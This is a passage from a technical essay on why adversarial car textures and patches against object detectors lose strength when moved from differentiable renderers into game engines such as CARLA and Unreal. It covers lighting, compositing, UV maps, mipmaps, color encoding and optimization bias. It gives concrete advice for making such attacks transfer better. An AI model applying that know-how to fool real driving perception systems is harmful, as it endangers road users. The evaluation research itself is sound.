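Fog can make an attack more effective. In the *ALLUDE* results, the FCA texture had no effect on DETR at clear noon but cut its mAP@50 to 0.06 in light fog, where the plain car and a car with random noise both stayed at 1.00. Leaving fog out of the optimization renderer can evidently make an attack look weaker as well as stronger.

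Weather presets also change several conditions at once. In *ALLUDE*, heavier rain comes with denser fog and dimmer sunlight, and the sample rain settings that Liu, Singh and colleagues publish for CARLA also move the sun. Their foggy scene differs from their sunny one only in the fog, so it is a better test of a single missing term.

### One pixel in both renderers

This example uses a point on a car door with the texture color (0.80, 0.20, 0.20) in red, green and blue. The numbers below are amounts of light on a linear scale, before the encoding that image files use. The light values are invented but plausible.

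In the simple renderer, a light factor of 0.8, as in the earlier shading example, gives the pixel (0.64, 0.16, 0.16), a clear red.

In the engine, a building stands between the car and the sun, so the car gets no direct sunlight. The sky has a brightness of (0.40, 0.50, 0.70), and dark buildings hide half of it from the door. The matte part of the paint therefore receives (0.20, 0.25, 0.35) and reflects (0.16, 0.05, 0.07). The clear coat over the paint also mirrors the sky. A camera 70 degrees off the door's perpendicular records about 16% of the sky's brightness in that reflection, or (0.064, 0.080, 0.112), whatever the paint's color.

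Suppose automatic exposure then doubles the brightness because the scene is dark. The textbook tone curve x / (1 + x) can stand in for Unreal's more complicated one.

| Step | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple renderer, final pixel | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Engine: sky light on matte paint | 0.160 | 0.050 | 0.070 |
| Engine: plus reflected sky | 0.224 | 0.130 | 0.182 |
| Engine: after exposure | 0.448 | 0.260 | 0.364 |
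| Engine: after tone curve, final pixel | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

The same paint is bright red in one image and a dull mauve in the other.

An adversarial texture depends on color differences between neighboring points, and these differences also shrink. If the next texture point is green, (0.20, 0.80, 0.20), the simple renderer draws it as (0.16, 0.64, 0.16) and the engine as (0.17, 0.36, 0.27). The two points then differ in red by 0.48 in the simple renderer's image and by 0.14 in the engine's.

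An attacker can recover some of this with expectation over transformation. Setting l_d to zero and giving the ambient light a blue tint of (0.20, 0.25, 0.35) reproduces the matte row of the table exactly, so optimizing under random dim, tinted lights prepares a texture for a car entirely in shade. A random color shift can imitate an even reflection. But no setting of the simple formula can cast the edge of a building's shadow across the hood or make a skyline's reflection slide over the paint as the camera moves.

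### Pasting the car into the scene

A differentiable renderer in these attacks usually draws the car and nothing else. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* gives this as the reason why attackers commonly overlay the car on real backgrounds. With the renderer's inputs written out, the masking formula is

I_adv = m × R(mesh, t, camera, light) + (1 − m) × I

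where I is the background image and m is a mask, equal to 1 on the car's pixels and 0 elsewhere. Wang and colleagues introduced the mask in FCA to replace a cruder method. An earlier attack had added the rendered car's pixel values to an image that still contained the original car, which made the optimization hard to converge. With addition, an old value of 0.5 and a new one of 0.4 give 0.9, so the old paint shows through.

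The gradient through this formula is m × ∂R/∂t, which is correct for the pasted image. The errors are in the image itself.

Shadows on the ground depend on the background image I. If the attacker pastes a car into an empty street, the car has no shadow and seems to hover. FCA's backgrounds were CARLA images that already contained the car, and the mask covered only the car, so the original car's shadow most likely stayed on the road beneath the new one. For a texture attack, that shadow is nearly right because the car's shape and position are unchanged. For a shape attack, it is slightly wrong because the unaltered mesh cast it. The road also keeps any colored light reflected from the old paint and receives none from the new paint.

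Occlusion depends on where the mask comes from. If a lamp post stands in front of the car, a segmentation network run on the CARLA image should leave the post out of the mask, so the post stays in front. If the attacker instead uses the outline of the rendered car as the mask, the car covers the post. Segmentation errors also show up in the composite. Labeling road as car exposes the renderer's blank background, and missing part of a bumper leaves the original paint visible. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) avoids the segmentation network. It renders the vehicle with its original texture in a physically based renderer and with the adversarial texture in a differentiable one, and it gets the mask by rendering the vehicle in the dark and thresholding the result. This should give a cleaner mask, but the adversarial paint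 still has the differentiable renderer's lighting.

The last mismatch is between the car's light and the scene's. The engine applies shadows, fog, exposure and a tone curve to the background but not to the pasted car. In the shaded street of the pixel example, the car would have a red value of 0.64, and in the foggy example it would keep its full contrast of 0.6 at a distance where the engine would reduce it to 0.18. The sun may also shine from the left on the buildings and from the right on the car. Researchers have tried several corrections. Liu, Wang and colleagues, who use the same mask formula, reduce the mismatch by recording the light in each CARLA image and passing it to a renderer that models reflections of the surroundings.

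### Filling a green screen

Attacks with flat patches, such as a poster on a wall or a sheet on the road, often use a different kind of compositing. The engine renders the scene with a plain colored board where the patch will go, and the researcher fills in the board afterward:

1. Find the board's four corners in the finished frame.
2. Compute the perspective transformation that maps a square patch onto those corners.
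3. Warp the patch and, in some versions, correct its color for the scene's light.
4. Replace the board's pixels with the warped patch, and put back any objects or shadows that overlapped it.

The engine has to render each frame only once. The warp is differentiable, so the attacker can run thousands of optimization steps on the saved frames.

Test suites have adopted the method. *Scenarios*, the documentation for Armory, a software package for testing attacks and defenses, describes a detection dataset of 165 CARLA images, each with a green screen and a record of the lighting. The choice of metric matters here too. On ten test images, small patches cut the detector's mAP from 0.43 to 0.19, but the rate of correctly found objects fell only from 0.57 to 0.54. Most of the damage came from false boxes, which rose from 0.8 to 7.6 per image. These results are for frames where the patch was filled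 in over the green screen, and the same patches might score differently if CARLA rendered them.

The color correction helps only partly. Liu, Singh and colleagues compare three versions of a patch on a sidewalk in CARLA. The pasted patch has no shadow on it although the spot is in shade. The color-corrected one blends in better but still has visible artifacts. The one CARLA renders looks like part of the street. They give no success rates for the three, so it is unclear how much these visual differences would reduce an attack's success. Shadow edges that cross the patch probably cause some of the remaining artifacts, because a single correction for the whole patch cannot reproduce them.

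Phute and colleagues report in *ALLUDE* that the calculated corner positions in video are rarely consistent from frame to frame, and that an error of a couple of pixels can drastically change the patch's appearance. The effect is larger when the patch is farther away and covers fewer pixels. Suppose a patch 200 texture points wide appears 40 pixels wide. Each pixel then covers five points, so a two-pixel error at a corner shifts the nearby pattern by ten points. If the pattern consists of blocks ten points wide, light blocks land where dark ones belong. When the same patch appears 400 pixels wide, the same error shifts the pattern by only one point.

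A printed poster does not change between frames, so Phute and colleagues argue that these errors make attacks look stronger, and defenses weaker, than they are. They show example frames but do not report scores for the same patch with and without the error. I am less sure than they are that the errors skew results in that direction.

An attacker who optimizes a separate patch for every frame can exploit the extra freedom, but the jitter is one more distortion that a single fixed pattern must withstand. Armory's video-tracking test requires the same patch throughout each video. Even with this restriction, the tracker's average overlap with the true box fell from 0.59 to 0.18.

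### Letting the engine draw the pattern

CARLA can also load a new texture onto an object while the simulation runs. The engine then applies its own shadows, reflections and occlusion to the texture, and researchers don't have to calculate the positions of its corners. However, every change to the texture needs a new render, and the render returns no gradient, so researchers tend to use this method for testing.

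Some attacks still work when moved into a simulator and others fail, though the two results here are single examples. Liu, Singh and colleagues applied a texture computed with ShapeShifter, an older attack on detectors, to a Tesla Model 3 in CARLA, and the model labeled the car an orange. Phute, Hull and colleagues illustrate *UnDREAM* with a patch that was optimized outside the simulation and stopped working once Unreal lit it as part of the scene, so the detector found the person the patch was supposed to hide.

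In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) optimized patches on recorded CARLA frames, then rendered them in CARLA on the road in front of driving agents, programs that steer and brake a simulated car. CARLA's daylight bleached the patches' colors. The researchers abandoned an attempt to model this effect and instead switched the patch's material to "Unlit". This removes the integral from the rendering equation and leaves only L_e, so the patch's emitted color doesn't depend on the scene's lighting. Some color differences remained, possibly because emitted light still passes through exposure and the tone curve. To allow for them, the researchers randomly varied the patch's brightness, contrast and saturation during optimization. They also blurred the patch to imitate a distant view.

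An agent called TCP then drove down the same road with no patch, with random noise, with a patch optimized without these adjustments, and with the adjusted patch. Only the adjusted patch stopped the car, and three repetitions gave the same result. The road, agent and victim model were the same each time, so the difference came from how well the pasted patches matched CARLA's rendering of them. The experiment does not separate the effects of color and blur. If the unadjusted patch also used the unlit material, as seems likely, then shadows and bleaching were already switched off, and the smaller mismatches in color and sharpness were enough to make it fail.

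## Texture layout, filtering and color encoding

Two renderers can put different patterns on the same car from the same texture file, even under identical light. Their meshes may map the file's colors to different panels, they may skip or blur fine detail differently when the car is far away, and they may interpret the stored numbers as different amounts of light.

### A block of color for each triangle

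A game engine reads a car's paint from one flat image through the UV map. Neural Mesh Renderer, as Kato and colleagues describe it, instead gives each triangle its own s × s × s cube of colors. The renderer uses the three barycentric weights of a point on the triangle as coordinates in the cube. Every triangle gets the same number of colors, whether it is a large one on the hood or a small one on the trim. With s = 4, that is 64 colors per triangle, or about 1.5 million across the Audi's 23,145 triangles.

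An attacker who optimizes these cubes has to convert them into a UV image before an engine can use them. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (Zhou, Lyu et al., 2024), the extended version of RAUCA, attributes this problem to the renderer's code, which can fill the cubes from a UV image but has no backward pass for that step, so the gradients stop at the cubes. FCA and DAS (an earlier camouflage that covers only part of the car) therefore optimize the cubes and then stretch and reshape them into an image, which changes the optimized pattern.

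Zhou and colleagues wrote the missing backward pass and found a second problem. The original code goes through the cubes cell by cell and blends the four nearest UV points for each cell. Where a triangle covers many UV points, the code never reads most of them, so they get no gradient and keep their initial random noise. The new code goes through the UV image instead, spreads each point's color over the eight nearest cells, and divides by the total weight, so every point gets a gradient.

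To see how much this helped, they made one texture with each version of the renderer and scored all three in CARLA. The plain car's AP@0.5 was 0.648 on YOLOv3 and averaged 0.751 across six detectors.

| Renderer used to make the texture | AP@0.5, YOLOv3 | AP@0.5, six detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Renderer | 0.078 | 0.201 |
| With corrected light | 0.014 | 0.091 |
| With corrected light and UV gradients | 0.010 | 0.082 |

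Correcting the light lowered the average by 0.110, and letting gradients reach the UV image lowered it by another 0.009. Two of the six detectors did slightly better against the last texture than against the one before it. The comparison also isn't fully controlled, because the penalty on abrupt color changes applied to the UV image in the last row and to the rendered picture in the other two. Still, the conversion seems to have weakened the attack far less than the missing light did.

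The plain renderer's figure is 0.078 in the later work and 0.64 in the original RAUCA paper. The two can't be compared directly because the later work used new training images, with a sticker-like surface instead of car paint, and randomly adjusted the rendered pictures.

Other renderers avoid the conversion. PyTorch3D offers colors per vertex, colors per triangle, or a UV image, and only the UV image has the layout an engine expects. *CNCA* (Lyu, Zhou et al., 2024), which generates camouflage with an image diffusion model, uses PyTorch3D because its gradients reach the UV image. It also rearranges the car's UV map to keep more of the bodywork connected, since the old map would have cut the generated picture into scattered pieces. Testing the texture in an engine therefore requires the rearranged map as well as the image.

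### The Audi's two UV maps

A UV image works only on a mesh with the matching UV map. Phute and colleagues ran into this problem with the Audi e-tron, whose CARLA mesh has the same triangles as the version used in the published attacks but a different UV map.

In the published version, the horizontal texture coordinate u runs from 0 to 1, and the left, right, front and rear of the car each have their own part of the image. In CARLA's version, u runs from 0 to 2, and the two sides of the car mirror each other. If a point on the left door has u = 0.3 and the matching point on the right door has u = 1.3, a renderer that repeats the texture drops the whole-number part and reads the column at 0.3 for both. If that column belongs to the roof in the published texture, both doors would show a strip of roof pattern.

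Renderers also differ in how they handle texture coordinates above 1. Mitsuba repeats the texture by default, according to its *Textures* documentation page, and so does nvdiffrast. PyTorch3D by default uses the color at the image's border, so every point on the right door with u above 1 would take its color from the last column, and the door would look streaked.

A separate error comes from the vertical coordinate v, which starts at the bottom of the image in the published mesh file and at the top in Unreal. The value of v in Unreal therefore equals 1 − v in the file. Without that correction, a panel that should read the rows at 0.1 reads the rows at 0.9. Some programs correct v automatically. Mitsuba 2 flips it by default when loading an OBJ mesh, so a file that was already flipped ends up upside down again. NVIDIA's manual advises users to find the cause of such errors instead of flipping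 coordinates at random until the picture looks right.

Phute and colleagues rebuilt the map inside Unreal Engine 5.7:

1. They copied CARLA's mesh into an editable form.
2. For each triangle, they replaced the UV coordinates of its three corners with those of the same triangle in the published mesh, with v flipped.
3. They wrote the new coordinates back into the mesh and left its materials and scale alone.

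This works only because the two meshes have identical triangles. Afterward the car still measured 485.6 × 203.3 × 164.9 cm, its seven material slots were intact, and the body's UV map was a single asymmetric tile. In a render, a test texture covered the whole car asymmetrically, and the result matched a reference picture. These checks show that the pattern is placed correctly, but not that detectors respond as they did in the original papers. The published textures did, however, rank in the same order as in earlier tests.

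Phute and colleagues' comparison with the published attacks holds the car's shape fixed but not the texture layout, although they argue that it is direct because the geometry is the same. They left their own texture on CARLA's mirrored map, which forces the same pattern onto both sides of the car and so leaves the optimizer fewer free variables than an asymmetric map would.

The way a renderer maps texture onto an object may also affect how easy the object is to attack. In ALLUDE's 100 random configurations, attacks succeeded on every traffic light and on no fire hydrant. Phute and colleagues attribute this difference to detectors recognizing hydrants mostly by outline and to Unreal mapping textures differently onto different objects.

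Some attacks don't use a UV map. *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023) repeats a square pattern across the car by position in space. It uses a depth image to compute the position and orientation of the surface at each pixel, then projects the pattern along the axis that the surface faces most directly. The same pattern can therefore go on any car. DAS and FCA textures fit one UV map, so *ACTIVE* leaves them out of its tests on other vehicles.

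According to Zhou and colleagues, this projection places the pattern differently during optimization than Unreal does afterward, and their side-by-side pictures show the mismatch. They attribute part of the gap between *ACTIVE* and their own attack to it, but they also trained their attack on many weather conditions, so we can't tell from the scores how much the projection matters.

### Fine detail at a distance

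Bilinear sampling blends the four texture points nearest a pixel's center. This works well when a car is close and each pixel covers about one texture point. When the car is far away, a pixel covers many points, but bilinear sampling still reads only four.

Mipmaps reduce the aliasing that occurs when a pixel spans many texture points. They are smaller copies of the texture, and the renderer builds each one by averaging 2 × 2 blocks of the one before, so a texture 2,048 points wide has copies 1,024 wide, 512 wide and so on down to a single point. The renderer estimates how many texture points each pixel spans and takes the base-2 logarithm to find which level to read. Trilinear filtering blends the two nearest levels.

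Suppose one side of a car spans 1,024 texture points from bumper to bumper and carries a checkerboard with squares 8 points wide and stored values of 0.1 and 0.9.

| Mipmap level | Points averaged | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 1 | 0.1 and 0.9, squares 8 points wide |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 0.1 and 0.9, squares 1 point wide |
| 4 | 16 × 16 | 0.5 everywhere |

If the car appears 300 pixels wide, each pixel spans 3.4 texture points, so the renderer reads between levels 1 and 2, and the squares are 2.3 pixels wide and easy to see. If it appears 60 pixels wide, each pixel spans 17 texture points, the level is 4.1, and the whole side looks plain gray.

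Bilinear sampling without mipmaps gives a very different image when the car appears 60 pixels wide: a bold checkerboard, with squares about 7.5 pixels wide, that does not exist on the car. Neighboring pixels read texture points 17.07 apart, and the pattern repeats every 16, so each pixel lands 1.07 points further along the pattern than the last. If the car comes slightly closer and appears 64 pixels wide, the steps are exactly 16 points and the whole side turns a single shade.

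An optimizer could lower the detector's score with false patterns like these, which an engine with mipmaps would never draw. Random camera distances during optimization should make this harder, because the false squares change size with every small change in distance.

Missing mipmaps also weaken the gradient. At 17 texture points per pixel along each axis, a pixel covers about 290 points, but its gradient reaches only four of them. Laine and colleagues measured the effect by recovering the texture of a sphere from pictures taken at widely varying distances. They drew the reference pictures at 4,096 × 4,096 pixels and scaled them down to 512 × 512 to avoid false patterns. After 20,000 steps, the learned texture matched the true one at 32.9 decibels with mipmaps and 25.6 without, or typical errors of about 0.02 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had tuned the learning rate for the version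 without mipmaps, so the test, if anything, favored that version.

None of the four main differentiable renderers uses mipmaps by default:

| Renderer | Default lookup | Mipmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Mesh Renderer | Interpolation inside the triangle's block | None |
| PyTorch3D | Bilinear | No option in its UV texture class |
| nvdiffrast | Bilinear | Used if the caller supplies the pixel's footprint or a mipmap level |
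| Mitsuba 3 | Bilinear | Optional |

Mitsuba 3 added mipmaps recently, and an earlier version of Mitsuba's documentation lists only bilinear and nearest-point lookup. Mitsuba depends on mipmaps less than the other renderers do, because its many rays per pixel land on different texture points. With enough rays, the distant checkerboard turns gray in Mitsuba too, but with one ray per pixel it shows the same kind of false patterns as in the other renderers.

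Mipmaps are standard in real-time graphics. NVIDIA's developer guide *Textures* recommends them for every texture where possible, mainly for speed. Unreal normally builds them when it imports an image, but a texture that a script sends to the running engine may have only the full-size level, so an evaluator should check.

Renderers that do use mipmaps can still differ at shallow angles. Suppose a pixel on the hood spans 2 texture points across the car and 16 along it. nvdiffrast chooses the mipmap level from the longer side of this area and averages 16 × 16 points, which erases 8-point-wide stripes running along the car. Game engines usually offer anisotropic filtering, which takes several samples along the longer side and would keep the stripes.

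Coarse patterns survive texture filtering better than fine ones, which may partly explain why a smoothness penalty helps attacks. Without the penalty, Zhou and colleagues' texture left the average AP@0.5 in CARLA at 0.160. A moderate penalty lowered it to about 0.08, and a very strong one lowered it only to 0.109. The penalty may also help the optimizer in other ways, which the experiment does not separate from the effect of filtering.

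Engines usually compress textures. The common BC1 format divides the image into blocks of 4 × 4 points and stores two colors per block. Each point then takes one of those two colors or one of two blends of them. These four colors lie on a straight line in color space, so a block that mixes red, green and blue points can't keep all three. Smooth paint hardly changes, but an adversarial texture that varies from point to point can lose much of its color. Mitsuba can also load compressed textures, but it returns no gradients for them.

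### Linear light and stored values

Image files do not store amounts of light directly. They use the sRGB encoding, which spends more of the 256 available values on dark tones, where the eye is more sensitive. For all but the darkest values, the conversion from a stored value v to linear light L, both between 0 and 1, is

L = ((v + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

The mid-gray value 128 is 0.502 on this scale, which gives L = 0.216. A surface stored as mid-gray therefore reflects about a fifth as much light as a white one.

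A renderer should convert the texture to linear light, compute the lighting, and encode the result in sRGB before saving it. On Windows, Unreal applies this encoding automatically when it sends the image to the display. Phute and colleagues found that on a Linux server without a screen, where most machine-learning code runs, Unreal saves the linear values by default. They published a configuration that forces the sRGB encoding.

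Omitting the color encoding changes a mid-gray pixel from 128 to 55, which makes the frame resemble dusk. In ALLUDE's dusk tests, random noise alone nearly hid the car from DETR, while plain paint did not. An evaluator who forgets the encoding could therefore mistake a weak texture for a strong attack, and a plain-car control might not reveal the error.

The same mistake can happen when a texture leaves the optimization renderer. Mitsuba converts sRGB image files to linear light when it loads them, but assumes that an array passed in from a program is already linear. If an attacker optimizes such an array and writes it to an image file without converting it to sRGB, Unreal will read the file as sRGB, and a point meant to reflect 50% of the light will reflect 21%.

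Simple renderers may skip the conversion, as Neural Mesh Renderer's shading formula does. If the texture holds ordinary stored values, halving the light then turns 128 into 64. An engine that shades in linear light converts 128 to 0.216, halves it to 0.108, and encodes the result as 92. Shaded panels are therefore darker in the simple renderer than in the engine, even before exposure and tone mapping.

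Averaging has the same problem. The distant checkerboard in the example became a gray of 0.5 because its stored values were averaged. A renderer that averages linear light, as a camera does, gets a stored value of 0.66.

### Porting errors and real differences

A scrambled or mirrored UV map, a flipped vertical axis, the wrong rule for coordinates above 1 and a missing sRGB step are all porting errors that a careful evaluator can remove. A single test texture would catch most of them. The evaluator fills it with numbered squares in known grays, gives it a material unaffected by the scene's lighting, and renders the car from the same camera in both programs with tone mapping off. Numbers on the wrong panel mean the layout is wrong, and mirrored numbers point to a flipped axis. If a gray of 128 renders as 55, the sRGB encoding is missing.

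Mipmapping is a real difference between the renderers, and the engine, which uses it, is closer to how a camera works. Each camera pixel collects light from the whole patch of car that it sees, so it averages fine detail much as a mipmap does. The attacker should add filtering to the optimization renderer, or render the car at several times the resolution and downsample by averaging, as Laine and colleagues did for their reference images. Computing lighting on stored texture values also creates a real difference, which an attacker can correct by converting the texture to linear light before shading and encoding the image afterward.

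Texture compression has no equivalent on a painted car, so an evaluator who wants to predict real-world success should turn it off in the engine.

Per-triangle blocks are converted to a UV image before the engine renders anything. If a researcher measures the first success rate on the blocks and the second on the converted image, retained success will include the conversion loss as if the engine had caused it. Loading the converted image into the optimization renderer and measuring the first rate there gives the correct baseline.

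## Why testing in the optimization renderer inflates success

Even after an evaluator fixes every porting error, an attack usually scores lower in the test renderer than in the renderer that produced it. The optimizer tries thousands of textures and keeps whatever lowers the detector's score in one renderer, R. Some of the final texture's effect comes from weaknesses the detector has in any picture of the car. The rest comes from details specific to R's rendering, such as a false checkerboard on a distant door or red paint that stays bright in the shade. A success rate measured in R includes both effects, but the second disappears in a different renderer, R′.

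### A detector with four texture values

Suppose a detector reports a car whenever its score is above 0, and the plain car scores 0.6 in both renderers. The attacker can change four texture values, each by at most 1 in either direction. Each value has a sensitivity, which is how much the score falls per unit of change in that value. The total fall in the score is the dot product of the changes and the sensitivities.

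In R the sensitivities are (0.4, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The best texture raises the values with positive sensitivities and lowers the one with a negative sensitivity, so the changes are (1, −1, 1, 1). The score falls by 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.0, to −0.4, and the detector misses the car.

In R′ the sensitivities are (0.4, −0.1, −0.2, 0.1). The same texture lowers the score by 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, to 0.2, and the detector finds the car. A texture made for R′ would use the changes (1, −1, −1, 1) and lower the score by 0.8.

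| Changes to the texture | Score in R | Score in R′ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 (found) | 0.6 (found) |
| (1, −1, 1, 1), best in R | −0.4 (missed) | 0.2 (found) |
| (1, −1, −1, 1), best in R′ | 0.0 (missed) | −0.2 (missed) |

The texture optimized for R lost 0.6 of its effect when rendered in R′. The second texture value still helps in R′, but only a third as much, which accounts for 0.2 of the loss. The third value now works against the attack, which accounts for the other 0.4.

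A sensitivity can change sign because of ordinary differences between renderers. In a simple renderer, each pixel is a weighted sum of texture values, so each sensitivity depends on those weights and on how the detector responds to the pixels. Suppose the third texture value reaches a pixel with weight 0.8, and the detector's score falls by 0.25 for each unit of brightness there. The sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. If R′ filters the texture differently and the value reaches the next pixel with the same weight, but extra brightness there raises the score by 0.25 per unit, the sensitivity becomes −0.2. The detector's response to a pixel can also change, because it depends on the rest of the picture.

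### The same bias in robot simulators

Robotics has a formal version of this argument. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, studied controllers that a program learns in a physics simulator before they run on a real machine. If the simulator is slightly wrong about friction, training can settle on a movement that works only with the wrong friction. They call the resulting overestimate the simulation optimization bias:

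bias = E[max over θ of Ĵ(θ)] − max over θ of E[J(θ)] ≥ 0

Here θ is the controller, Ĵ is its average score in the simulators sampled during training, and J is its score in one randomly drawn simulator. The bias can't be negative, because picking the best controller separately for each sample does at least as well, on average, as picking one controller for all samples.

The four-value example has the same structure. Suppose an attacker picks R or R′ by a coin toss, finds the best texture there, and reports its effect in the same renderer. The reported effect will be 1.0 or 0.8, an average of 0.9. But no single texture can average more than 0.7 over the two renderers, because the average sensitivities are (0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.1), whose absolute values sum to 0.7. The bias is therefore 0.2. In the other renderer, the two textures lower the score by only 0.4 and 0.6, an average of 0.5, so the average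 loss on moving between renderers is 0.4.

Muratore and colleagues also prove that the average overestimate never grows, and generally shrinks, as the number of simulators sampled in training increases. Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the number of camera views and kept the renderer the same. When they optimized a shape for five views spread over a 60-degree range, the classifier gave the intended wrong label in 28% of new views from that range, compared with 48% when they used fifteen views.

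The theorem assumes that the training simulators and the target come from the same distribution, and its guarantee holds on average over many draws. Renderers don't quite meet these conditions, because a basic differentiable renderer always leaves out shadows and reflections and so is not a random draw from a distribution centered on Unreal. The theorem gives reason to expect inflated scores in general, but it can't guarantee them for a particular pair of renderers.

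*Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments* (Meloni, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2021) comes close to showing this selection. It optimized textures in PyTorch3D and rendered them again in the Unity game engine, using the same classifier for both. A tennis racket was the hardest object to attack when the classifier was Inception-v3. With a limit of 0.05 on the size of the texture changes, accuracy over 60 views fell by 5% in PyTorch3D and not at all in Unity. With a limit ten times larger, it fell by 97% in PyTorch3D and by 7% in Unity. Nearly all of the gain from the larger limit was specific to PyTorch3D.

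However, the result depends on the classifier. A racket texture made against the smaller MobileNetV2 at the larger limit cut accuracy by 100% in PyTorch3D and by 94% in Unity.

### The inverse crime

Testing an attack in the renderer used to optimize it resembles a mistake that has been known for decades in research on inverse problems, and that the mathematicians Colton and Kress called an inverse crime. An inverse problem means working back from measurements to their cause, such as finding the shape of an object from the sound waves it scatters. Researchers often test a method on simulated measurements. They commit an inverse crime if they simulate the measurements with the same model that the method uses to interpret them. Any error in the model then affects both the measurements and their interpretation and cancels, so the method looks more accurate than it is.

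Such an error can be large. In *Implicit data crimes*, Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) measured a related effect in magnetic resonance imaging, where algorithms reconstruct a picture from incomplete scanner data. Public databases mostly hold finished pictures that scanner software has already enlarged and smoothed, and researchers compute artificial "raw" data from them. Shimron and colleagues took true raw data, applied the scanner's usual twofold enlargement, and ran three standard algorithms on both versions. The measured error was 26% to 42% lower on the processed data, although the algorithms were the same. Algorithms trained on processed data also gave worse pictures when applied to unprocessed data.

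The usual remedy closely resembles a re-rendering test. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods that image the inside of the body from electrical measurements on the skin, recommends generating simulated data with an independent model. At minimum, that model should use a much finer mesh that is not a subdivision of the reconstruction mesh, because a subdivision keeps the original edges. *AdjointFlow* (2026), a recent method for inverse problems such as seismic imaging, follows a similar rule. For one task, its developers trained it on data from an eighth-order numerical solver and tested it on data from less accurate fourth- and sixth-order solvers.

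The advice about meshes also applies to renderers. Redrawing a PyTorch3D attack at a higher resolution, or without blur, is like subdividing the same mesh. It can show how much one setting contributes, but the new image still uses PyTorch3D's lighting formula and texture lookup. A re-rendering test needs a renderer with different code for those steps.

The bias is worse for attacks than for inverse problems. In an inverse crime the shared error happens to help, but an attack's optimizer repeatedly changes the texture in whatever direction lowers the score, so it moves toward any renderer error that helps.

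*The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) objects to a blanket ban on using the same model to generate and invert data. In one example, the task is to locate a mirror from a wave it reflects. Using the same model for both steps shows that a single frequency fits infinitely many evenly spaced positions, while adding a second frequency identifies the true one. A researcher who used different models could mistake this ambiguity for modeling error.

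The score in the optimization renderer is still worth measuring. If a texture fails even there, the cause is the optimizer or the loss function, not a change of renderer. But it is a mistake to present that score as an estimate of success elsewhere.

Wirgin adds that real measurements carry no such risk, because nobody knows the exact model that produced them. The same is true of photographs of a painted car. An attacker who both optimizes and measures success on Unreal's frames still runs the risk, because the same program renders the images for both steps.

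### Why targeted attacks should lose more

An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the one wrong label that the attacker chose. Suppose an attacker wants a turtle labeled "rifle". These invented scores show how the attack could partly survive a change of renderer:

| Label | Plain turtle in R | Attacked turtle in R | Attacked turtle in R′ |
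|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Jigsaw puzzle | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Rifle | 0 | 6 | 2.5 |

In R the classifier scores "rifle" highest, so the attack succeeds by both the targeted and untargeted standards. In R′ the texture still keeps the classifier from recognizing the turtle, but "rifle" loses part of the score it gained through optimization, and "jigsaw puzzle" scores highest. The attack therefore succeeds only by the untargeted standard.

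Most of the evidence for this difference comes from changing the victim model instead of the renderer. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that untargeted attacks on images transferred easily between classifiers, while targeted attacks almost never kept their intended label. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) still describes targeted attacks as strictly more difficult than untargeted ones.

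*S4ST* (2024) offers an explanation. In plain targeted optimization, the surrogate's confidence in the target label soon approaches 1 and the gradient fades. Meanwhile, the surrogate's internal representation of the image becomes less like those of other classifiers, so the attack depends increasingly on features that only the surrogate has. Attacks could similarly come to depend on features that only one renderer draws. The shape attacks of Xiao and colleagues are consistent with this, since they lost almost all their targeted success in the ray tracer Mitsuba but kept much of their untargeted success.

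Targeted attacks can still succeed in a different renderer, though. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, used nvdiffrast to make targeted attacks on the classifier ResNet-101. The classifier returned the chosen label for 89% of the images rendered in nvdiffrast and 84% of those rendered in Blender.

The method restricted the search by adjusting the parameters of a small neural network and a grid of features that together produce the vertex colors, instead of choosing each color freely. This gave smoother and more natural-looking patterns. A version that set vertex colors directly had a higher success rate on the surrogate, ResNet-101, at 99.9%, but reached at most 9% on ten other classifiers, where the restricted method reached 52% to 89%. The selection argument predicts this trade-off. The comparison changed the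 victim model but used nvdiffrast throughout, so it shows how the restriction affects overfitting to a classifier and only suggests that it also reduces overfitting to a renderer.

Hiding a car from a detector is closer to an untargeted attack, because the attacker needs only a low score for the car and doesn't care what else the detector reports.

### What averaging over lights and views can fix

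Expectation over transformation reduces the inflation when the attacker's random lights and views happen to cause the same changes as the new renderer. Suppose that in R the third sensitivity is 0.2 in direct sun and −0.3 when the sun is low. The average is −0.05, so the optimizer lowers the third texture value instead of raising it. The attack now lowers the score by 0.6 instead of 1.0 in R in direct sun, but by 0.8 instead of 0.4 in R′. It works better in R′ even though its success rate in R looks worse.

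If the sign change comes from a reflection that R never draws, the third sensitivity stays at 0.2 under every light the attacker samples. The optimizer then raises the third value as before, and the texture fails in R′. Testing on new views in R can't reveal this failure, because those views lack the reflection too.

Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that, for printed objects, nobody can sample the true distribution of photographs without modeling all the physics involved. They instead averaged over an approximation that included camera noise, random lighting changes and errors in the printer's colors. Most photographs of their turtle still got the intended label.

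*R-PGA* points out that averaging the loss ignores its variance. In the four-value example, suppose the attacker could average over R and R′ directly. The third sensitivities, 0.2 and −0.2, cancel, so the third texture value does not affect the average. With that value raised by 1, the texture reduces the score by 1.0 in R and 0.4 in R′, and the attack fails in R′. With it lowered by 0.5, the texture reduces the score by 0.7 in both, and the attack succeeds in both. Both textures reduce the score by 0.7 on average, so expectation over transformation rates them as equally good.

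### Failure to transfer is not robustness

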